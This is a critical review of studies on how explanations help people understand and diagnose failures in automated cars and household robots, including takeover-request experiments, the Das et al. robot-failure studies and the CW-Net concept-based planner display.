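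In the second experiment, some drivers learned beforehand why the system might malfunction and what it would then do to stay safe. Their trust did not dip after the malfunction. They may have recognized what was happening, or the briefing may simply have reassured them. Kraus et al.'s questionnaires measured trust and how reliable, predictable and competent the car seemed, but not whether drivers could name the cause.

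### A reason given after the takeover

Drivers have little time to take in a reason during an urgent takeover. *Why Do I Have to Take Over Control?* (Wiehr, Hirsch and colleagues, 2021) cites a review of 25 studies in which drivers had an average of 6.4 seconds to take over and reacted in about 3 seconds. Being told the reason can also slow them down. *Investigating the Design of Information Presentation in Take-Over Requests in Automated Vehicles* (Colley, Gruler and colleagues, 2021) describes an earlier experiment in which a fog alert made drivers more comfortable with the takeover but slower to complete it.

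Explaining the request afterwards avoids this conflict. Körber, Prasch and Bengler (2018) tested the idea with 40 people in a driving simulator. Each person experienced three takeovers, some with more obvious causes than others. Only half of the participants then received an explanation for each request. Everyone rated their acceptance of the system before and after the drive, and their trust in it before and after each takeover.

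The people who received explanations felt more strongly that they had understood the system and the reasons for the takeovers. Acceptance was equally high in both groups and did not change over the drive. Trust fell after the takeover for roadworks in the group that received explanations, but stayed the same after all three takeovers in the other group. The researchers concluded that explanations had no overall effect on trust or acceptance.

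The result makes a large effect on trust unlikely, but with 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. A simple comparison of two groups of that size has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.9 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. Repeated ratings from the same people raise that chance somewhat.

The fall in trust after the roadworks may have been sensible. Roadworks are common and human drivers usually manage them, so learning that the car could not cope is a good reason to trust it less near the next ones. If so, the explanation brought trust closer to the car's actual ability, even though the trust score went down. The fall may also have been chance, since only one of the six before-and-after comparisons (three takeovers in each of two groups) showed a drop. To find out, the researchers would have to ask separately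 about trust at roadworks and trust elsewhere, instead of relying on a general trust rating.

None of the reported outcomes measures whether participants could name the true cause. A false explanation might have raised their sense of understanding just as much. The simulator suited a stricter test, because the experimenters chose what triggered each takeover and varied how obvious it was. They could have added a fourth takeover without an explanation and asked both groups to name its cause. If the group that had received explanations did better, its members would have learned something about the car that they could apply to a new event, rather than just remembering what they were told.

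### Reasons after the car overrules the driver

A driver who receives a takeover request at least knows that they are in charge, but after a protective intervention they may not know whether the steering wheel will respond. Dixon, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Authoritative Control Interventions in Automated Driving to Support Driver Understanding, Trust, and Reliance*, studied what a car should display after such an intervention. In a simulator, 46 people experienced interventions in two driving scenarios. The car either blocked the driver's control or took it away, and then showed one of three versions of a text message.

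The messages differed in whether they gave "why" information, the reason for the car's behavior, or "how" information, the division of control between driver and car. In an invented example, "Cyclist in your blind spot" would be a "why" message and "The car is now steering" a "how" message. Wiehr and colleagues summarize earlier work that used "how" differently. Its "how" message was "the car is braking", which is really a "what" explanation. In that work, too, people preferred the reason, "obstacle ahead".

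Dixon and colleagues report that "why" information led to better understanding, more trust and more appropriate reliance than "how" information. This is plausible, because a driver whose steering wheel suddenly resists can already feel that the car has intervened but may not know why. Their abstract mentions no test in which drivers had to name the true cause, so the gain in understanding is not evidence that drivers identified the cause more accurately.

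The finding about appropriate reliance is also hard to interpret, because drivers cannot choose whether to rely on the car while it is blocking them or steering by itself. Reliance can therefore be measured only by what drivers say they would do, or by what they do once they have control again. The abstract also describes no false interventions, and without them a general rise in acceptance would look like more appropriate reliance. A direct test would include some interventions for nonexistent hazards and measure whether "why" messages helped drivers object to those while still accepting the justified ones. This differs from testing whether drivers obey takeover requests from an unreliable assistant.

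Drivers' evaluation of the car's behavior depended mainly on the driving scenario, and the text messages had only a minor influence. The two scenarios seem to have differed in the type of intervention as well as in the traffic. Dixon and colleagues report that gaze varied with the scenario, and that drivers glanced at the display more often when the car took control away than when it blocked them. Part of the scenario effect may therefore reflect how the car intervened.

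Similarly, an earlier study by Dixon, Schneider and colleagues (2023) found that drivers responded more positively to interventions in safety-critical scenarios (p = .021) and were willing to give the automation more control in them (p = .018). Drivers apparently judge an intervention largely by how dangerous the situation looks. This is reasonable when the danger is real and visible, but it is a poor way to identify faults. Drivers may approve when a car brakes for a false detection in heavy traffic, yet suspect a fault when it correctly avoids a hazard they never saw. A "why" message could help most when the driver missed the hazard, but it would need to be strong enough to change the judgment the driver has already formed from the view outside.

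### Feeling aware and being aware

Colley and colleagues measured how much people felt they knew and tested part of their actual knowledge. They first reviewed 32 publications on takeover displays and found almost none that related the information on the display to the driver's awareness of the situation. They then ran an online experiment in which 225 people, who had no controls to take over, watched a video of a car driving itself along a highway towards a construction site. The car requested a takeover after 50 seconds, and the video ended 11 seconds later.

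The researchers randomly assigned the participants to nine groups of about 25. One group saw no takeover request at all, which represented a silent failure. The other eight saw one of four displays, either with a warning sound alone or with a spoken message as well:

- The abstract display announced that a takeover was necessary and counted down to it. The spoken version was "Please take over control."
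- The "less abstract" display added the reason. The spoken version continued with "Roadwork ahead."
- The "less specific" display gave details such as the distance to the takeover, nearby vehicles and the speed limit.
- The specific display also highlighted relevant objects in the scene, such as traffic signs.

After the video, participants answered four factual questions about the number of people on the construction site, the speed limit there, whether their car had overtaken a truck, and the color of the vehicle in front. They then rated their own awareness of the situation on a standard questionnaire, and also rated the car and its display. None of the questions was about why the car had requested a takeover, so participants were not scored on naming the true cause.

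The table shows the average number of correct answers out of four and the average agreement (from 1 to 5) with the statement that the car had shown all relevant information.

| Display | Correct answers, sound only | Correct answers, with speech | "All relevant information", sound only | "All relevant information", with speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | 1.16 | 1.12 | 3.76 | 3.88 |
| With the reason added | 1.16 | 1.20 | 4.16 | 3.88 |
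| Less specific | 1.72 | 1.40 | 3.96 | 3.88 |
| Specific | 1.72 | 1.84 | 3.76 | 4.12 |

The group without a takeover request answered 1.72 questions correctly and gave a rating of only 2.72.

The gap between self-rated and tested awareness is clearest when that group is compared with the people who saw the specific display without speech. Both groups averaged 1.72 correct answers, but the people with the display rated their awareness significantly higher on the questionnaire, at 22.5 against 16.0. *Human-Aware Agentic Driving* (2026) makes the same general point, that better ratings of takeover information need not mean better objective awareness.

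Adding the reason for the takeover made almost no difference to the test score, which is not surprising, since a message such as "Roadwork ahead" does not help people remember details such as the color of a car. Without speech, the group that saw the reason gave the highest rating of all groups for having received the relevant information, yet answered no more questions correctly than the group that saw only the request. People's sense of having the relevant information was therefore a poor guide to what they had noticed.

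The more detailed displays seem to have improved awareness, but much of the improvement comes from one question. Sixteen of the 25 people who saw the "less specific" display without speech knew the speed limit, compared with two of the 25 who saw only the request and its reason. The two groups did equally well on the other three questions combined, so the speed-limit question accounts for the whole difference between their average scores (1.72 against 1.16 correct answers out of four). The "less specific" display had shown the speed limit, so the group that saw it did better by remembering a number from the screen.

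Colley and colleagues also write that adding speech significantly reduced the information people took in, but the test they report supports an effect of how specific the display was, not of speech. Averaged over the four displays, scores were 1.39 with speech and 1.44 without, a negligible difference.

The four questions are an imperfect test of awareness. Two had so few possible answers that someone who guessed at both, never choosing "Don't remember", would average about 0.7 correct answers on them. A driver can also be ready to steer through roadworks without remembering the color of the vehicle ahead. The questions may therefore have missed a real benefit of the displays. The researchers told participants to watch the whole trip attentively, which probably helped the group without a request. A real Level 3 user might be reading a book and would need the request just to look up. The researchers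 consider a warning necessary, and they acknowledge that results from watching a video may not carry over to the road.

Even so, participants drew conclusions about the car that the display didn't support. People who saw the abstract display without speech rated the correctness of the car's road-sign recognition at 4.24 out of 5, compared with 3.24 in the group that got no takeover request, although that display showed nothing about signs. Only two of the eight displays differed significantly from no request on this rating, so the evidence is suggestive. If the effect is real, a well-presented takeover could make a driver more confident in the perception software without telling them anything new about it.

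### Reasons that a driver can check

Drivers can easily verify roadworks by looking ahead, but other reasons mix things they can see with guesses. Wiehr and colleagues had 23 people aged 21 to 29 try four ways of handing over control in a simulator, each in a different traffic scenario. In one scenario, participants heard a spoken explanation telling them to watch an "erratic red car ahead" that had changed lanes three times in ten seconds, followed by "The driver may be ill or drunk." They could see the lane changes but had no way to check whether the other driver was ill or drunk.

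The participants preferred advance notice and spoken explanations to a beep alone. The experiment measured preferences, which do not depend on whether the guess about the driver is right. In all four scenarios, the explanation described another road user as the hazard, so it never had to identify a defect in the participant's own car.

Colley and colleagues point out that a car with all the information about a situation could perhaps drive through it without handing over. Cars may therefore request takeovers partly because they lack information, and some of what they display about the situation may be wrong. A driver can catch a misread speed limit by looking at the road sign, but can't check a message attributing a sudden stop to a badly aligned lidar by looking outside the car.

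## Identifying the cause of robot failures from explanations

In two experiments, researchers planted faults in a household robot that picks up objects, rather than in a car, and marked people's diagnoses as right or wrong. *Explainable AI for System Failures* (Das, Banerjee and Chernova, 2020) tested 45 people recruited online. *Explainable AI for Robot Failures* (2021), by the same researchers, tested 70 people in a stricter version of the experiment.

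### The task and the planted faults

In both experiments, a simulated robot with wheels and one arm has to carry an object, such as a milk carton, from a dining table to a kitchen counter. Its software divides the job into seven actions, including driving to the table, recognizing the object and grasping it. If an action fails, the robot halts until a person helps.

The researchers introduced six faults. Four are external, meaning a person in the kitchen could see them: the object is too far away, too close to other objects, hidden from view, or missing from the place where the robot is looking. The other two are internal and leave no visible sign in the room: the robot's estimate of its own position is wrong, or its motors are malfunctioning. Combining the six faults with five objects gave 30 possible failures, each with one cause and one correct remedy.

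The explanations varied in how much they told people. For a hidden object, the wording (slightly shortened) was:

| Type of explanation | Wording |
|---|---|
| Failed action | The robot could not find the object. |
| Failed action with context | The robot could not find the object because it is hidden from view. |
| Failed action with history | The robot finished scanning but could not find the object. |
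| Failed action with context and history | The robot finished scanning but could not find the object because it is hidden from view. |

"Context" also covers the robot's own condition. When the motors failed, the context explanation in the 2020 experiment said so.

### How the researchers scored the answers

In the 2020 experiment, one group received no explanation, a second received explanations that named the failed action, and a third received explanations that also gave context. Participants watched three videos of successful runs and then twelve of failures. For each failure, they named the action that had failed and chose a remedy. The researchers calculated the percentage of correct answers to each question. Participants also rated their confidence and how hard it was to find a remedy.

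Both types of explanation stated the failed action, so the first question mainly tested whether people had read the text. The researchers also did not measure how well each group could diagnose failures before reading any explanations.

The 2021 experiment corrected both problems. Participants had to name the cause of the failure, not just the failed action, and they first diagnosed six failures without help. They then diagnosed twelve new ones, two for each cause, with one of the four types of explanation or none, and learned their accuracy after each one. For every failure in both stages, they saw animated clips of the robot's last actions and three views of the final scene.

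The researchers used the F1 score, which penalizes missing a cause as well as naming it when it is absent:

$$F_1=\frac{2TP}{2TP+FP+FN}$$

For a given cause, $TP$ is the number of failures a person correctly attributes to it, $FP$ is the number they wrongly attribute to it, and $FN$ is the number it caused that they don't attribute to it. Someone who answers "hidden from view" for all twelve failures is right about the two caused by hidden objects and wrong about the other ten, so their F1 score for that cause is 4/14, or 0.29.

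Each person's result was their F1 score in the second stage minus their score in the first, calculated separately for causes (failure identification) and remedies (solution identification). Subtracting the first score accounts for differences in initial skill, and the group without explanations shows how much people improve through practice and feedback alone. The researchers recruited 80 people and excluded ten who had answered everything correctly in the first stage, which left 13 to 15 in each group.

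### Scores with and without explanations

In the 2020 study, people who read either type of explanation were significantly better than those who read none at both naming the failed action and choosing a remedy. When the researchers marked the answers, people given context also had significantly better remedies than those told only the failed action. However, these two groups did not differ significantly in how difficult they rated choosing a remedy.

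The table below shows the main comparisons from 2021. The first three rows combine groups. For example, "Context" covers everyone whose explanation gave context, with or without history.

| Comparison of improvement | Naming the cause | Naming the remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Context against no explanation | t = 3.73, p = .001 | t = 3.12, p = .007 |
| Context against failed action without context | t = 2.92, p = .014 | No significant difference reported |
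| History against no explanation | t = 3.45, p = .003 | t = 3.19, p = .006 |
| Internal faults: context and history against no explanation | t = 3.96, p = .002 | t = 2.86, p = .044 |
| External faults: context and history against no explanation | t = 3.05, p = .027 | No significant difference reported |

Given the group sizes, these statistics imply that context had a large effect. People who were given the context improved at naming the cause by about 1.2 standard deviations more than those given no explanation, and by about 0.8 more than those told only which action failed.

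### Why context and history might help

"The robot could not find the object" could mean that the object was hidden or that it was missing, and these need different remedies. Adding "because it is hidden from view" puts the answer in the explanation, so people could score well by repeating what they had read, as in the barrel survey. Unlike in that survey, the stated cause here was known to be true.

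Choosing a remedy is a better test of understanding than naming the cause, because the explanation did not include a remedy. In 2020, explanations with context helped people choose remedies more than explanations that gave only the failed action, but the 2021 paper reports no such advantage. The evidence that context helps people choose a remedy is therefore weaker than the evidence that it helps them name the cause.

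Including history in an explanation can help people rule out earlier steps as the cause of a failure. If the robot has finished scanning the table, it has probably reached the right place, so the problem is more likely to be in recognizing the object. But the significant results for history come from comparisons with people who received no explanation. The researchers report no significant difference between the same explanation with and without history, which is the comparison needed to isolate history's effect.

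The statistics for history are also inconsistent. When an analysis compares three groups, the overall F statistic must be at least half the square of any pairwise t statistic. For remedies, a t of 3.19 requires an F of at least 5.1, but Das and colleagues report an F of 1.38 (p = .25). Either the two figures come from different statistical models or one of them is wrong.

### Faults that nobody can see

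The researchers conclude that explanations with context and history are especially useful for internal faults. This makes sense because people can see that a carton is out of reach, but without an explanation they may have to guess whether a robot is lost or has broken motors.

Compared with no explanation, explanations with context and history had a clearer effect on naming internal causes than external ones, and a significant effect on choosing remedies only for internal faults. However, the paper does not report a test of whether the benefit was larger for internal faults. Each person also diagnosed only four internal failures in the second stage, so one or two lucky guesses could noticeably change their score.

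If the pattern is real, it matters for cars, because occupants usually can't see perception and planning faults. Kenny and colleagues later used explanations to reveal internal faults in a real car.

### Automatically generated explanations

A person who knew which fault had been planted wrote the explanations in these comparisons, but a working robot has to produce its own. Das and colleagues therefore trained a neural network to generate a sentence, one word at a time, from data such as the robot's speed, the distance to the object and the status of each action.

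In the 2020 paper, the network produced exactly the right sentence 89.7% of the time. In 19.6% of cases where the robot's motors were malfunctioning, it described the robot as driving normally. In 2021, the researchers trained ten versions on kitchen scenes and tested them in an unfamiliar office, where average accuracy was 81.8%. Sometimes the network's explanation for a motor fault was that an object was too far away, so someone who believed it would move the object without fixing the robot.

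The researchers then used the version that had done best in the office for a second experiment with 41 new participants, in groups of 12 to 15. Those who read its explanations improved more at naming the cause than those who read none (p = .0005). The difference for remedies was not quite significant (p = .06).

The generated explanations did about as well as the handwritten ones, and neither score differed significantly. Das and colleagues call them "just as effective", but the groups were so small that the data are also compatible with a difference of roughly 0.8 standard deviations in how well participants named the cause. The test also favored the network, because participants saw the same 12 office failures that the researchers had used to select its best version.

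Some of the explanations shown to participants may have been false. A version with average accuracy would have produced about two false explanations in every twelve, though the chosen version presumably did better. The paper does not report how many were false or give separate results for those cases, so it cannot show whether participants accepted false causes.

More recent systems are better at finding the cause. *HEXAR* (Love, Gebellí and colleagues, 2026) gave each part of a home robot its own explanation method and used a selector to choose among them. In 180 tests on a physical robot, 97% of the explanations included the true cause and 7% contained a false statement. The figures were 73% and 28% for a single language model that read all the robot's logs.

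Merging the results of every method identified the true cause in 92% of tests but introduced false statements in 32%. In one case, the merged explanation contained both the true cause, that the robot could not drive because it was charging, and a false one, that its plan had been faulty. A reader would still have to work out which was true. Three of the researchers graded the explanations themselves and left the effect on users to future studies.

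### Explanations that miss the cause

A follow-up experiment came closer to testing misleading explanations. In *Semantic-Based Explainable AI*, Das and Chernova (2021) divided 90 people into six groups of 15 and showed them pictures of objects that a robot had failed to pick up. Participants again diagnosed failures first without help and then with either one type of explanation or none.

One group read context explanations from the earlier system, which covered only a few simple causes, such as an object being hidden. These explanations could not convey, for example, that the robot had left a vase alone because the vase was fragile. Das and Chernova report that the explanations had "adverse effects" on people's understanding of failures caused by properties like fragility. They do not report a direct comparison with giving no explanation, so it is unclear whether these explanations were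 reliably worse than none.

True but irrelevant information also made explanations less helpful. Some explanations listed all the system's information about the object's position and properties, while others gave only the details relevant to the failure. Across all failures, people who read the shorter explanations improved significantly more at identifying the cause (p < .001). The difference remained when the researchers supplied correct lists, so software errors cannot fully explain it.

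### Working with a physical robot

In *Effects of Explanation Strategies to Resolve Failures in Human-Robot Collaboration*, Khanna, Yadollahi and colleagues (2023) tested similar explanations with 55 people who worked with a real robot to fill a shelf. They measured whether participants resolved each failure and how quickly, but not whether they could name the cause.

In the first round, when the robot could not pick something up, more than 80% of people succeeded in helping it, whichever level of explanation they heard. When it could not reach a shelf, only 18% succeeded after hearing just the failed action and a request for help, compared with 61% of those who also heard the cause and the last successful action (p = .03). The longer message also made a more specific request, to put the object on the shelf the robot could not reach, and this may have helped more than knowing the cause.

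When an object was too heavy, 82% of people succeeded after hearing only the failed action, 55% when they also heard the cause, and 97% with the full explanation. Only 11 people heard each of the two shorter messages, so the drop from 82% to 55% may be due to chance. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the three levels of explanation.

In *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2024), 24 participants reviewed a physical robot's recorded failures and typed when and why the robot failed. They used video or other displays, one of which included a running commentary written by a language model. The paper reports that the commentary gave the best results overall, but also that its accuracy was similar to that of video alone. Its clearer benefit over video was speed. Showing participants all the sensor data did not make them more accurate than video did.

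### What carries over to a car

The robot in the 2021 experiment halted and waited. Participants took 20 to 40 minutes for the whole session of 18 failures, or one to two minutes per failure. In *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026), a simulated Level 2 car silently steers towards a motorcycle and will hit it unless the driver acts in time, which leaves the driver no time to read about causes. The robot results are more relevant to explanations that people read after the car has stopped or the trip has ended.

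By the time a driver gets an explanation of a car's failure, the evidence needed to check it has often gone. After a robot fails, a carton stays on the table while someone considers whether it is out of reach, but a cyclist who confused a car's perception software has ridden away. A car would probably need to replay the scene along with its explanation to give the driver a comparable chance to check it.

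Diagnosis was also easier in the kitchen because every trial contained one fault from a small set, and participants received feedback. A driver may face several faults at once, or a car that is working properly, and will rarely learn whether a guess was right. The remedies differ too. Someone can move a carton closer to a robot, but a driver cannot repair a car's planner, so the driver's remedy is usually to take over, avoid certain roads or report the problem.

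Neither of Das and colleagues' papers measured whether people relied on the robot appropriately afterwards, and correctly identifying a fault may have little effect on that. In *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (2026), participants watched videos of robots and then bet on either the robot's next attempt or a fair coin, with $2 at stake. They were willing to rely on the robot again once it succeeded, regardless of how it had failed. Drivers might likewise regain confidence after a few uneventful miles, even if the fault is still there.

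No driving experiment up to 2026 appears to have repeated Das and colleagues' test with a car. In a similar simulated driving study, reported in *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025), 232 people encountered errors in a car's explanations. The errors reduced their comfort in relying on the car, preference for leaving it in control, satisfaction with the explanation and confidence in the car's driving. These results suggest that many participants noticed something wrong, but they don't show that participants could have named the true cause.

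## CW-Net: explanations inside a real self-driving car

Kenny and colleagues, at MIT and the self-driving car company Motional, displayed explanations of a planner's decisions on the dashboard of a real car. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to supervise the car and take over when it drove unsafely. In three situations, the display suggested that the obvious diagnosis was wrong. Kenny and colleagues had to work out each cause afterwards, because the faults were the planner's own, unlike the ones Das and colleagues had planted in their robot. They did not measure how often the driver named the true cause.

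The method is called the concept-wrapper network, or CW-Net. Its developers released a preprint in November 2024, and *Nature* published the paper on 2 September 2026.

### How the original planner chooses a path

Perception software gives the planner a description of the scene, $s$, rather than camera images. This description covers the car itself, the other road users, the map and the route. One part of the network, $G$, generates $k$ candidate paths, $\tau_1$ to $\tau_k$. Another part, $H$, condenses the scene into a list of numbers, $h$. A third, $E$, combines $h$ with each path $\tau_i$ to produce another list, $z_i$, which describes that path in that scene.

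The last layer, $R$, turns $z_i$ into the score for resemblance to human driving, $r_i$, and the car follows the path with the highest score:

$$\hat\tau=\tau_{\hat\imath},\qquad \hat\imath=\arg\max_{i} r_i,\qquad r_i=R(E(h,\tau_i)).$$

The network learned to score paths by inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a scoring rule that would lead to an expert's choices. An engineer can't tell from the numbers in $z_i$ whether the car is slowing for a cyclist or a parked van, because no single number stands for either.

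### Adding the concepts

CW-Net removes $R$ and puts two new layers in its place. The first is a concept classifier, $C$, which converts $z_i$ into a list of values, $c_i$, with one value for each named concept, such as "approaching stopped vehicle", "close to another vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The second is a new scoring layer, $R'$, which receives only those values:

$$c_i=C(E(h,\tau_i)),\qquad r'_i=R'(c_i).$$

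The car then follows the path with the highest $r'_i$. The preprint's illustration shows readings of 35%, 72% and 12% for the three concepts. The readings can total more than 100% because a car may be close to a cyclist and a parked vehicle at the same time.

The researchers trained both new layers together and left $H$, $G$ and $E$ untouched. The classifier learned from scenes that carried labels for the type of situation. The scoring layer learned to pick whichever path the original planner would have picked, using a cross-entropy loss. If $b$ is the original planner's choice, the standard form of that loss is

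$$L=-\log\frac{e^{r'_b}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}e^{r'_j}},$$

which shrinks as path $b$ scores further above the others.

CW-Net therefore copies the original planner's mistakes as well as its skills, so engineers can use it to learn about that planner. In simulations on nuPlan, a large benchmark for planners, the two versions differed by less than 1% on every driving measure.

On the road, the dashboard showed a map with the objects the car had detected, the chosen path in green, and the concept values for that path as percentages. Unlike the messages about a broken sensor or a hidden milk carton, the display did not name a cause. To diagnose a fault, the driver had to notice which percentage rose or stayed low as the car acted, and work out what that meant.

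### Are the explanations faithful?

Kenny and colleagues base their claim of faithfulness on the network's structure. $R'$ receives only the concept values, so nothing else about the scene can affect a path's score. In the MIT News article *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, Kenny argues that this design "provides certain guarantees around the explanations".

The guarantee covers less than it may seem to, partly because the car chooses by comparing paths, but the dashboard shows only the chosen path's concept values. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the planner has two candidate paths, and that $R'$ doubles the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" and subtracts the value for "close to another vehicle".

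| Candidate path | Approaching stopped vehicle | Close to another vehicle | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
| Drive on | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.7 |

The car stops, and the dashboard shows 80% and 30%. The 30% did not affect the choice, because it lowered both paths' scores equally. If driving on had also had a value of 0.8 for a stopped vehicle, the two paths would have tied, but the dashboard would still have shown 80% for the stopping path. A high percentage is therefore part of the winning path's score, but it may not be the reason that path won.

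A direct test would be to take a recorded stop, set "approaching stopped vehicle" to the same low value for every candidate path, and recalculate the scores. If the planner then chose to drive on, the concept caused the stop. The preprint reports no such test, though it would take little computation because only the last layer would have to run again.

It is also uncertain how well the names fit the percentages. The labels describe scenes, and all the candidate paths at any moment share one scene, so the labels alone provide little basis for ranking the paths. The percentages can reasonably differ somewhat between paths, since one path may pass nearer to a parked car. But because the researchers trained the classifier and the scoring layer together, the percentages may also carry information about the paths that has little to do with the displayed names. The explanation would then still be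 faithful to the calculation, but the names would mislead the driver.

On scenes it had not seen in training, CW-Net had an average precision of 23% and an average recall of 77%, according to the preprint. Precision is the share of the classifier's flags that match the label, and recall is the share of scenes with a given label that it flags. If a concept applied to 100 scenes and had exactly these rates, the classifier would flag 77 of them, along with about 258 scenes where the concept does not apply. The average F1 score was 0.31.

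MIT News reports that the researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million labelled examples, which lets it identify concepts accurately in many settings. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* reports that the published paper's supplementary results still show classification errors.

False alarms do not make the explanations unfaithful, but frequent ones make a concept's name a less reliable description of the scene. If the car is not approaching a stopped vehicle in most scenes that trigger "approaching stopped vehicle", a driver can infer from the reading that the planner is scoring paths as it would near a stopped vehicle, but can infer little about what is on the road.

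### The traffic cone

The road tests took place on a closed course or private lot. At one spot the car reliably stopped beside a traffic cone, with nothing in its way. *Phantom braking in automated vehicles*, a paper on such sudden and unexpected deceleration, treats it as a by-product of a trade-off in which a system that favours avoiding accidents will sometimes brake for nothing and risk being hit from behind.

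The driver blamed the cone, but on the display, "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before the car stopped. If the cone was responsible, the car should drive on once it was removed, whereas removing it should make no difference if the planner was treating the place as one with a stopped vehicle ahead.

The researchers removed the cone, and the car stopped again in the same place. They aligned the recordings of the two runs by stretching and compressing them in time, then measured the distance between them, with a smaller distance meaning a closer match. The distance was 1.12 for the concept reading and 1.6 for the car's speed, compared with an average of more than 200 for random events. Two stops at one location would probably resemble each other far more than random moments of driving anyway, so these figures mainly confirm that removing the cone changed almost nothing.

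The revised diagnosis was that the planner had "hallucinated" a stopped vehicle, as the researchers put it. The rerun is stronger evidence against the cone as the cause than for this new diagnosis. Only the concept reading points to a stopped vehicle over the other remaining causes, so the case for the diagnosis depends on how faithful and well named that concept is.

The diagnosis also does not show what triggered the planner's response. Kenny and colleagues acknowledge that CW-Net can indicate that a scene resembles training scenes with stopped vehicles but cannot explain why. *Causally Reliable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a general problem with networks that base decisions on named concepts, the family of designs on which CW-Net draws. These networks learn statistical associations and cannot distinguish coincidences in the training data from causal links. For example, if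 stopped vehicles in the training scenes often stood beside a certain kind of kerb, the kerb alone might raise the reading for stopped vehicles.

A driver who accepts the revised diagnosis knows that cones are not the problem, but cannot predict which other empty stretches of road will cause a stop. Finding the trigger would take more reruns, each changing a different part of the scene, until the reading dropped. Elimelech and colleagues automated that sort of search for obstacles in a simulator, but on a test course somebody has to move each object and drive the car round again.

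Hwang, Pan and Bareinboim argue that, in general, "what if" questions cannot be answered reliably from a model and past observations alone, whether the model is a black-box predictor or one based on concepts. An engineer can set a concept to zero and recalculate the score, but that does not show how removing the cone from the road would have changed all the concepts together. Running the car again without the cone takes longer, but it requires no assumptions about how the concepts depend on one another.

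### The pick-up area

The car also stopped repeatedly shortly before a passenger pick-up and drop-off zone. The driver first thought the zone had caused the stops, which was reasonable because a car might well be instructed to stop there. But the display showed a high reading for "close to another vehicle", and vehicles were parked beside the car.

This time the driver tested the suspected cause shown on the display rather than their own. The driver took manual control, moved the car farther from the parked vehicles and switched self-driving back on. The reading on the display fell and the car began to move. The revised diagnosis was that the parked vehicles had kept the car from moving.

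This supports the display more directly than the cone test did, because the failure disappeared when the displayed cause was reduced. But the comparison was less controlled, because repositioning the car also changes its angle to the road, its distance from the zone and the paths available to it, whereas removing a cone changes only one thing. In the simulations, the planner had also performed slightly worse when starting from a stop, so some of the trouble may have been a general difficulty in setting off. Moving the parked vehicles instead of the car would have separated these possibilities better.

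For this test, the researchers used a variant of CW-Net that runs the concept classifier in parallel with the scoring of paths. This weakens the structural argument for faithfulness, because the score no longer has to pass through the concepts. A concept's reading could rise and fall with the car's behaviour without contributing to it.

Kenny and colleagues also fitted the relationship between the reading for "close to another vehicle" and the car's speed across all their other tests. The fitted intercept accurately predicted when the car would stop and start near the pick-up area, which makes it less likely that the match was a coincidence. This is still a correlation, however, and cars tend to go slowly near parked vehicles for many reasons.

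### The cyclist

In the last case, the car did nothing visibly wrong. The researchers wanted to know whether it would stop safely for a cyclist, and it stopped every time. The cyclist crossed the road, swayed or stayed still, depending on the test. The driver approached the cyclist and switched on self-driving at whatever speed felt safe, and that speed also determined how fast the car then went.

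According to MIT News, the driver assumed the car was stopping because it had detected the cyclist. But the "close to cyclist" reading stayed below 1% throughout each test. As the driver became aware of this reading, they began to engage self-driving at lower speeds. In the first round of tests, the car took a running start from far back, and in the second it started from a standstill closer to the cyclist.

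Published accounts differ on what stopped the car. MIT News reports that the model "wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist" and that an emergency braking procedure took over when the car got too close. Momchil Tomov, one of the paper's senior authors, writes in *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (2026) that the car was "properly detecting and stopping for the cyclist" but that a safety backup system did the braking.

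The preprint resolves most of the conflict. The car's perception system detected the cyclist, but the planner lacked suitable input features for cyclists, so the detection had no effect on its choice and it selected paths that would have hit the cyclist. The car's built-in rule-based systems then overruled the planner and forced a stop. The Rundown gives the same sequence. The word "detect" in the MIT account is therefore misleading if readers take it to mean that the car's sensors missed the cyclist.

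The driver's first diagnosis was half right. The car did stop because of the cyclist, but the planner had no part in the stop. Repeating the run without the cyclist would not have exposed the mistake, because the car would presumably have driven on and the driver would have taken that as proof that the planner was responding to cyclists. Changing the scene can show which object mattered without showing which component responded to it. To identify the component, the researchers had to look inside the system and compare the planner's chosen path with what the car did.

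The driver could act sensibly without the full diagnosis. A reading near zero beside an obvious cyclist was reason enough to doubt the planner, and driving more slowly gave the driver and the backup systems more time. But the change in behaviour is only weak evidence that the display had an effect, because nobody repeated the tests with a driver who could not see the concepts. A driver may grow more careful anyway after several test runs towards a cyclist.

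A low reading can also lead an engineer to the wrong repair. In the preprint, the researchers suggest that CW-Net may have failed to recognise the cyclist because the training data contained too few cyclists or because the training method handled rare examples badly. In either case, more examples might help. They would do little if the planner's input left out necessary information about cyclists, but the percentage on the dashboard looks the same in all these cases.

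### Locating the fault with the display

Tomov's statement that "If the car brakes, it's because a given concept triggered it" is true only of braking that the planner chose. The cyclist tests show that other systems can brake while every relevant concept is low. The concept readings come from one stage in the middle of the software, so on their own they cannot show whether the stage before it supplied wrong information or the stage after it failed to carry out the plan.

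The rest of the dashboard can provide some of the missing information. The map shows what perception has detected, and the green line shows the planner's output. Comparing these with the concepts and the view through the windscreen can narrow down where the fault is. The following combinations are inferences from the design, and the researchers did not test whether drivers can use them.

| What the driver sees | Likely location of the fault |
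|---|---|
| The map shows a vehicle on an empty road, "approaching stopped vehicle" is high, and the planned path stops | Perception, which has reported a vehicle that does not exist |
| The map shows no vehicle, "approaching stopped vehicle" is high, and the planned path stops | The planner |
| The map shows a cyclist, "close to cyclist" is low, and the planned path runs into the cyclist, but the car stops | The planner, with a backup system doing the braking |
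| The map is correct and the planned path continues along a clear road, but the car stops | Control software or a backup system |

Only the first two rows matter for the stop at the cone. The researchers attribute that stop to the planner, but they don't say whether the map showed a vehicle during the test. If it did, the planner responded correctly to a perception error, and the same high reading would point to a fault in perception instead.

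CW-Net's explanations can miss some faults even within the planner. The researchers chose the concepts in advance, and "puddle" is not among them, so the display could not show that the planner had reacted to a puddle. In the main version of CW-Net, the reaction would still have to pass through the available concepts, and the driver might see a rise in "approaching stopped vehicle" instead. The display would accurately reflect the calculation but lead the driver to look for the wrong cause.

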